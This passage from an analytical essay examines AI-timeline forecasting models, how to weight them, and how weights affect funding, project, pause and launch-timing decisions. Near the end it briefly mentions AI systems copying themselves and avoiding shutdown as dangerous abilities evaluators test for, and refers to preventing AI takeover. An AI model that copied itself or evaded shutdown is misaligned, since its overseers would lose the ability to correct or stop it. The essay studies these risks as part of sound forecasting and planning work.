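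But the survey and the model defined TAI differently. In the survey, it meant a year in which the world economy ends up more than 15% above its previous peak. In the model, it means that somebody can afford enough computation to train the system. The survey also asked about AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has a comparably profound effect. The superforecasters answered 13% and the experts 25%, which would raise the limits on w to about 25% and 38%. Much of the apparent distrust of the model may therefore be doubt that even very capable AI would make the economy grow so fast.

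The tournament also had no questions about how much computation TAI requires, so the exercise kept Epoch AI's figures. A forecaster who thinks the requirement is much higher could accept the model's structure but get a probability far below 53% by entering their own number.

Some of the answers were inconsistent. The superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, and the experts gave 16% and 10%, although the chance by the later date can't be lower. These inconsistencies are much smaller than the gap of about 49 points between the model and the direct answers, so they can't explain most of it.

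It would have helped to separate these explanations if forecasters had also been asked how likely TAI is by 2070, assuming the computation that the model requires is affordable by then. A low probability would mean that the forecaster rejects the model. If the probability were high and the forecaster's own inputs made that computation likely to be affordable, their inputs and conclusions would conflict.

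### Faults to look for

Many users will keep most of the default values, so whoever chooses the defaults largely determines the forecast those users get. The Direct Approach's default median was 2036 in the tournament exercise of August 2023 and 2033 in Convergence Analysis's session, and it is 2029 on the page today. Epoch AI lists its changes in a public log, which is good practice, but the technical appendix still has older defaults. According to the log, Epoch AI replaced a range of 34% to 91% for yearly growth in spending in October 2023, but the appendix's formula still produces that range. A reader who rebuilds the model from the appendix will get an outdated forecast.

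A median shown alone can also mislead, because it leaves out the chance that TAI arrives much later or never. With the superforecasters' inputs, the Direct Approach gives a median of 2065 but also a 34% chance that TAI will not have arrived by 2100. Until January 2024, the tool's graphs left out that possibility because they rescaled the distribution as if TAI were certain to arrive this century. If the true chance of arrival by 2100 is 80%, this rescaling turns a 40% chance by some earlier year into 50%.

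Some tools run the model once with every input at its median, while others run it many times with random inputs and report the median of the results. The two methods can give very different answers. In the uplift formula, suppose that AC requires an uplift of 20, that the present uplift is equally likely to be 1.1, 2 or 2.2, and that its doubling time is equally likely to be 4.5, 5 or 10 months. The median inputs, 2 and 5 months, give a wait of 21 months. The nine possible combinations give 18, 19, 20, 21, 34, 38, 40, 42 and 76 months, so the median of the runs is 34. Moving the inputs away from their medians can shorten the wait only slightly but can lengthen it a lot, which a single run at the medians doesn't show.

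Results vary somewhat between runs because each run is random. Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar averaged five runs for each result, and excluded three of roughly 50 results because their medians were after 2100, many decades from the rest. After consulting Epoch AI, they concluded that this was very likely a glitch. In August 2023 Epoch AI also fixed a fault that sometimes made consecutive runs with the same inputs give identical results, which would have made the forecast look more precise than it was.

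With any tool this flexible, a user can also keep adjusting the inputs until the date looks right. Yudkowsky suspected people who use biological anchors of doing this. Writing down the inputs before seeing the result helps, as long as the user also reports every later change.

### What a good tool would display

A good tool for testing weights would hide the result until the user has entered a first set of inputs, and it would save every run. It would draw each component's whole curve next to the combined one, and show the median together with the chance that AI arrives after 2100 or never. It would also show each weight as the user entered it and as the tool applied it, so users could see which weights the tool had reduced. The same screen would give the definition of the milestone, the version of the model, and how much results typically vary between repeated runs.

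Displaying the breakeven weight next to the headline forecast would also show users how close they are to a different conclusion. Epoch AI's staff gave biological anchors an average weight of 0.50, and the chance of TAI by 2100 falls below 50% once that weight drops below about 0.48.

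## Which disagreements about weights change a decision?

A disagreement about a model's weight matters only if the two proposed weights lie on opposite sides of the breakeven weight, the point at which the conclusion changes. Calculating the breakeven weight takes one line of arithmetic for a claim about a combined probability, and a little more for a choice between two plans.

### Breakeven weights for a claim

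Take the claim that the chance of arrival by year t is above some threshold p*. With two models, the combined probability equals the threshold when the first model's weight is:

w* = (p* − F2(t)) / (F1(t) − F2(t))

The two models that Epoch AI's staff trusted most were biological anchors and semi-informative priors. Biological anchors gives a 47% chance of TAI by 2050 and 78% by 2100, while semi-informative priors gives 11% and 20%. If these were the only two models, the median arrival date would be before 2100 if biological anchors had a weight above (50 − 20) / (78 − 20), or 52%. The chance of TAI by 2050 would be above 25% if that weight were above (25 − 11) / (47 − 11), or 39%.

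When each staff member's weights on these two models are rescaled to sum to 100%, the weight on biological anchors ranges from 25% to 91%. Five of the eight weights are above 52% and seven are above 39%, so the staff were split over the median but nearly agreed about 2050. With all five models, only three of the eight staff members had a median before 2100, because the other two outside-view models also give late dates. A breakeven weight therefore applies only to the set of models used to calculate it.

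The formula can also give a weight above 1, which is impossible. For a chance above 10% by 2030, it gives (10 − 6) / (8 − 6) = 2, so no weighting of these two models produces a chance that high.

### When several weights can move

With three models, every possible set of weights is a point in a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one model. The sets of weights that give exactly the threshold probability form a straight line across the triangle. With five models the space has four dimensions and is hard to picture, but the boundary is still a flat cut through it:

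w1·F1(t) + w2·F2(t) + ... + w5·F5(t) = p*

Because the cut is flat, compromise is safe. If two people's weights both support a claim, any average of their weights supports it too.

The smallest shift in weight that makes a claim fail is a useful measure of how firmly the claim holds. That shift moves weight from the model with the highest probability to the one with the lowest. At Epoch AI's average weights, the chance of TAI by 2100 is 51.05%. Brain emulation gives 88% and the insights-based model 15%, a gap of 73 points, so moving 1.05 / 73, or about 0.014, of the total weight from brain emulation to the insights-based model lowers the chance to 50%. If the change is spread over all five weights, each can change by less than one percentage point, which is not much more than the rounding in the printed weights.

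Some individual answers are much less sensitive to the weights. Respondent 3 would have to move 0.30 of the weight from biological anchors to the insights-based model for the median to fall after 2100. Respondent 5 would have to move 0.29 to biological anchors for it to fall before 2100. For Respondent 7, moving 0.02 would be enough to change the answer. A short debate about weights could do that, but Respondents 3 and 5 would need to rethink the inside view altogether.

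### Two projects and one crossing point

Crossing 50% has no practical consequence by itself. What matters to a funder or a researcher is whether a different weight would lead to a different choice. Under a mixture, the expected value of an action is a weighted sum:

expected value = w × (value if A is right) + (1 − w) × (value if B is right)

This is a straight line in w. Unless the lines for two actions coincide, they cross at most once, so the choice between the actions has at most one breakeven weight.

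Take the two exponential models again, A with a median of 4 years and B with a median of 40. A fast project is worth 6 units if TAI takes more than 2 years and nothing otherwise. A slow project is worth 10 units if TAI takes more than 10 years. Under A, the chance of a wait longer than 2 years is 71%, so the fast project is worth 6 × 0.71, or 4.24. The other values follow in the same way:

| | If A is right | If B is right |
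|---|---|---|
| Fast project | 4.24 | 5.80 |
| Slow project | 1.77 | 8.41 |

The fast project is better by 2.47 units under A, and the slow one is better by 2.61 under B. If w is the weight on A, the two projects are equally good when w × 2.47 = (1 − w) × 2.61, which gives a breakeven weight of about 0.51.

| Weight on A | Combined median (years) | Fast project | Slow project | Gain from learning which model is right |
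|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 5.80 | 8.41 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 27.3 | 5.49 | 7.08 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 14.4 | 5.17 | 5.75 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 10.4 | 5.02 | 5.09 | 1.24 |
| 0.6 | 7.9 | 4.86 | 4.42 | 1.05 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 4.55 | 3.10 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.24 | 1.77 | 0 |

As A's weight rises from 0 to 0.5, the median falls from 40 years to 10.4, and the slow project is still the right choice. When the median falls another 2.5 years, to 7.9, the slow project is no longer the right choice. Someone who followed only the median would have paid more attention to the first change, even though only the second affects the decision.

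The slow project is the better choice when 10 times the chance that TAI takes more than 10 years exceeds 6 times the chance that it takes more than 2. That is the case when the chance of TAI taking more than 10 years, given that it takes more than 2, is above 60%. Two forecasters' disagreement affects this choice only if their estimates of that conditional probability fall on opposite sides of 60%, whatever their medians are.

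### The cost of a wrong choice and the value of finding out

Choosing the wrong project loses little value when the weight is near breakeven. Suppose a planner puts 0.5 on A and picks the slow project, but 0.6 would have fit the evidence better. At 0.6, the slow project is worth 4.42 units and the other 4.86, so the planner loses 0.44 units, a loss that decision theorists call regret. Regret grows by about 0.05 units for each percentage point that the weight on A is above breakeven. With 0.9 on A, choosing the slow project would lose almost 2 units.

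Finding out which model is right, however, is most valuable near the breakeven. At equal weights, a planner who knew the right model would get 4.24 units half the time and 8.41 the other half, an average of 6.33. Without that knowledge, the planner can expect at most 5.09, so the knowledge is worth about 1.24 units. The two results are compatible because, at the breakeven, the two projects are equally good bets, but each is a bad choice under one of the models.

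Real evidence rarely settles which model is right. If a study is equally likely to move A's weight from 0.50 to 0.45 or to 0.55, it is worth only 0.09 units. If the weight starts at 0.2 and the study can move it only to 0.15 or 0.25, the study is worth nothing for this choice, because the slow project is the better choice at both weights.

### Dividing the money

So far the planner has had to choose one project. If the value of each project grows in proportion to the money it gets, being free to divide the money changes nothing, because every dollar does more good in the better project. Most funders expect diminishing returns instead. Suppose a project's value grows with the square root of its share of the budget. The best split is then:

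fast share / slow share = (value of fast / value of slow)²

In the table, the fast project's best share is 32% when B has all the weight, 49% at equal weights, 55% when A has 0.6, and 85% when A has all the weight. The best share no longer flips sharply at 0.51. A funder who used the 49% split when the right weight on A was 0.6 would lose only about 0.01 units out of 6.6.

Diminishing returns thus make disagreements about weights much less urgent, but returns don't always diminish. Half a budget is wasted on a laboratory that needs a minimum staff before it can do anything, and one person can't usefully complete half of each of two doctorates. Choices like these still have breakeven weights, at which the better option changes.

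### How far apart are two forecasts?

People usually describe a disagreement about arrival dates by comparing medians. In August 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project's update pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AI that outperforms top experts were no closer together than before, even though both dates were now nearer. The ratio of the longer wait to the shorter one had therefore increased.

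Lifland replied that the ratio is a poor measure, because medians of one day and ten days differ by a factor of ten but justify much the same actions. The difference in years is also misleading, because a one-year gap matters more when TAI is about a year away than when it is about ten years away. Lifland wanted a measure between the two.

Regret is one possible measure of the distance between two people's forecasts. It is the amount one person would lose by acting on the other's forecast. In the two-project example, the distance between forecasters with medians of 40 and 10.4 years is zero, because both choose the slow project. Forecasters with medians of 10.4 and 7.9 years choose different projects. If each acted on the other's forecast, one would lose 0.07 units and the other 0.44. The drawback of regret is that the distance between the same two forecasts changes with the decision being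 made.

### When to spend safety funds

A funder who wants AI to go well can spend quickly, in case it arrives soon, or invest the money and spend more later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model that takes an arrival-date distribution and returns a spending schedule. Each year a single funder divides money among safety research, influence over AI developers and savings. Research and influence together make up "preparedness", and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The funder maximises:

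U = ∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−d·t) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t, Q(t) is the chance of success given the preparedness reached by then, and d is a discount rate of 2% a year for other events that could make the work useless. For any fixed schedule, U is a weighted sum over arrival dates, so its value under a mixture is the weighted average of its values under each model, as in the two-project example.

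These are the best average spending rates for the years up to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

The community of funders that the model describes was spending at most 3% a year. Every rate in the table is higher, so the advice to spend faster did not depend on which of the three medians was right. How much faster did depend on it, but mainly between 2030 and 2040. Moving the median from 2040 to 2050 lowers the rate by three points or less. (The model starts in 2022, so a 2030 median meant a wait of eight years.)

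A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI comes early and slower spending if it comes late. In the model, it is sometimes better to save for late dates even when early ones are more likely. This happens when the discount rate is low and the chance of success is small in the near term but would rise steeply after a few decades of preparation. Two funders could agree on every arrival-date weight and still disagree about the budget because one thinks the near-term cases are hopeless.

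In an earlier model, from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, the recommended spending rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with early arrival dates. The choice of decision model can therefore matter about as much as the choice of date. Cook and Corlouer's model has around 40 inputs, and Cook admits to thinking about some of them for only five minutes. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, and it doesn't explicitly count research funded by others.

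Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, then used the model to ask how much a funder gains from better weights. One arrival-date model has a median of 2027 and the other a median of 2039. The table gives the discounted chance of success when the funder follows the best schedule for one model and either model turns out to be right:

| Schedule | If the early model is right | If the late model is right |
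|---|---|---|
| Best for early arrival | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Best for late arrival | 0.178 | 0.172 |

A funder who went from being certain of late arrival to being certain of early arrival would gain 20% by switching schedules, and one who went the other way would gain 35%. If these were the only two schedules, the early one would be better when the early model had more than 0.045 / (0.035 + 0.045), or 56%, of the weight. At equal weights, learning which model was right would raise the chance of success by about 10%.

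The true gain at equal weights is smaller, because a funder can also follow a schedule between the two. *How important are accurate AI timelines* computes the best schedule for every weight and finds little or no gain from changing a weight by less than ten percentage points. Even moving from 40% to 60% gains very little. People who are nearly certain of early dates, and wrong, have the most to gain from rethinking their weights, because they spend money that would otherwise have grown.

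The amount of money available can matter more than the weights. In Cook and Corlouer's model, halving it lowers the discounted chance of success from about 32% to 22%, a larger proportional loss than following the wrong one of Cook's two schedules. Their 2022 count of the money available included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, who lost that fortune the following month.

### How long may a project take?

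A researcher deciding whether to begin a doctorate, a book or a new organisation faces a simpler version of the problem. If the project has value only if it is finished before TAI arrives, its expected value is its full value times the chance that TAI arrives later. A five-year project with a one-in-five chance of being too late has an expected value of 80% of its full value, so its full value must be at least 1.25 times that of work that is useful immediately to justify choosing it.

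The table gives this hurdle for the two exponential models.

| Length of project | All weight on B | Equal weights | All weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.04 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| 5 years | 1.09 | 1.50 | 2.38 |
| 10 years | 1.19 | 1.97 | 5.66 |

The weights affect whether to choose a five-year project over immediate work only if the project would do between 1.09 and 2.38 times as much good. Above that range the project is the better choice whatever the weights, and below it immediate work is. The range is much wider for ten-year projects. A person's best option is often several times better than the next one, so quite a few long projects are worth choosing even under a forecast that leans towards early dates.

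The calculation undervalues projects that do some good before they finish, such as a doctorate that produces papers in its second year. It may also set the deadline too late. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* proposes planning around the date when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than the date when AI reaches some level of ability. If those decisions come a year before TAI, a five-year project finishes in time only if TAI is more than six years away, and its hurdle at equal weights rises from 1.50 to 1.59.

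### Whether to back a pause

Preparing for a pause in AI development has a cost whatever happens, and much of the benefit comes if TAI arrives early. Suppose preparation costs C and prevents a loss of L if TAI arrives within three years. It is worthwhile when:

F(3) > C / L

Model A gives a 40.5% chance of arrival within three years, and model B gives 5.1%. If the loss from being unprepared is 5 times the cost of preparing, preparing is worthwhile when the chance of arrival exceeds 20%, which requires a weight on A above 0.42. If the loss is 20 times the cost, the threshold falls to 5%, and preparing is worthwhile at any weights because both models exceed it. If the loss is only twice the cost, the threshold is 50%, which neither model reaches. Disagreements about the weights therefore don't change this decision for people who think the stakes are very high or fairly low.

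In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues argued that if AI that can replace human AI researchers is coming in 2027, pausing or substantially slowing frontier development is extremely urgent, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their argument relies on both the date and their view that companies are not on track to make such a system safe. They add that China could probably steal the method for training it. A reader who accepts 2027 but thinks the companies are on track has much less reason to back a pause. A reader who expects 2032 but doubts that the companies are on track may want negotiations to begin now, because treaties take years.

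How long a pause should last depends even less on arrival dates. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the moment when somebody could launch a superintelligent system and asks how long to wait, considering only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, and Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would extend this to about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then gives a longer expected life than never launching, unless the chance that the launch kills everyone is above about 97%.

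Waiting allows the risk to fall, but people die in the meantime. A simplified version of the trade-off ignores the relatively few years lived before launch. If m is the yearly death rate and k is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

m / (m + k)

A remaining life expectancy of 40 years implies an annual chance of death, m, of 2.5%. Suppose the risk from launching AI starts at 50% and falls at a rate of k per year. If k is 10%, it is best to launch once the risk reaches 20%, which takes about nine years. If k is 50%, the target is lower, but the risk reaches it in less than five years. If k is 2%, the target is 56%, so the starting risk is already below it and waiting isn't worthwhile. Bostrom finds the same pattern in the full model, where very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch and most of the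 best delays are under ten years.

The formula doesn't include an arrival date. The date can still matter indirectly, because a later arrival leaves more time for safety work, which probably lowers the starting risk. Whose interests count also matters. Bostrom sets future generations aside in this analysis, and notes that much longer delays can be best for someone who includes them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also suggests that people who disagree about AI risk don't disagree mainly about arrival dates. It describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. By the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried group. Yet both groups thought that AI better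 than humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work would probably exist by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88%. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, which the worried group expected in 2045 and the sceptics in 2450. Changing the weights on models of AI's arrival would leave most of that disagreement in place.

The participants also searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator like METR would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

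That figure measures changes in belief, and its importance for a decision depends on the probability at which someone would choose differently. In the study's example, a worried participant starts at 25% and will move to either 6.2% or 29.7%, depending on the answer to one question. If this person backs a pause whenever the risk is above 5%, they will back it after either answer. With a threshold of 10%, they will stop backing it if their estimate falls to 6.2%. One sceptic wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying is 1% or 25%.

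### Planning for a wide range of dates

At equal weights, A and B together give a 23% chance of arrival within 3 years, a 26% chance between 3 and 10 years, and a 51% chance that it takes longer. A plan that suits only one of these periods therefore has, at best, about an even chance of being suitable. This is the basic reason to plan for the whole distribution rather than its median. Experts still disagree, many forecasters are very unsure of their own forecasts, and the evidence may not settle the question until it is too late to prepare.

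A third project shows what a planner can lose by using a single date. It takes five years and is worth 8 units if TAI takes longer than that. At equal weights its expected value is 5.35, higher than that of either the fast or the slow project. But a planner who treated the 10.4-year median as the arrival date would pick the slow project, because it would seem certain to yield its full 10 units. The third project has the highest expected value of the three whenever A's weight is between 0.40 and 0.64, so people whose weights differ within that range would still choose the same project.

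The arrival date affects which work is worth doing as well as how much time there is to do it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, today's leading American companies very probably build the system, and plans that use existing safety techniques are especially valuable. By 2035 other companies or a government project may have overtaken them, and by 2045 China is about as likely as the United States to lead. Outreach to students, support for junior politicians and building a safety community in China have time to produce results in the later worlds. Some of that work has to start now, so a planner can't prepare for 2027 first and for 2045 afterwards.

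Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that plans covering many possible dates should give early ones more attention than their probability alone would justify. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each extra person makes a bigger difference. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it may grow roughly with the logarithm of the total work, and the value of one more unit of work is then inversely proportional to that total. People today also have a clearer idea of what would help with AI that arrives soon than with AI that arrives later.

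With S for arrival within 20 years and L for arrival in the 50 years after that, the comparison is:

value of work on S / value of work on L = (pS / pL) × (nS / nL) × (rL / rS)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be, and r is the total work that each case will receive. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians of the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on late arrival, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

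A second model assumes that work done now attracts more work later, which favours the late case. It replaces the last two ratios with the ratio of past work on the two cases, which has a median of 3, and the result is 0.66. The early case comes out ahead if it has more than 6% of the combined probability in the first model, or more than 25% in the second. The median estimate was 18%, between the two thresholds. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models.

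The researchers' estimates of the relative probability of early arrival ranged from 0.17 to 1.7, a factor of ten. Their estimates of how much more work the late case would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30, a factor of more than 20. Cotton-Barratt notes that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. At least in this group, debating how many other people would be working on the problem might have been more useful than debating dates.

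Forethought agrees that early dates are more neglected but thinks other factors matter too. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, and two members of its team estimated that the future would be worth 1.29 or 1.54 times as much after arrival in 2035 as after arrival in 2027. If the two dates were equally likely, someone trying to prevent a takeover should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk there by at least 1.29 or 1.54 times as much as in 2035. If 2027 were half as likely as 2035, these thresholds would double to about 2.6 or 3.1. Forethought warns that a slightly different model, or repeating the exercise on another day, could reverse its ranking of the dates.

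Its advice differs by role. Experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should probably focus on the early case, where skilled people are scarcer than money. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because large sums take time to spend well. People trying to improve the long-term future in other ways, such as preventing a small group from seizing power, should tentatively plan for 2045.

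A large organisation can cover several of these cases at once. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, one of its teams works on what to do if TAI arrives within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different dates. Its staff can work this way without agreeing on a median date, but they still have to decide how many people and how much money each team gets.
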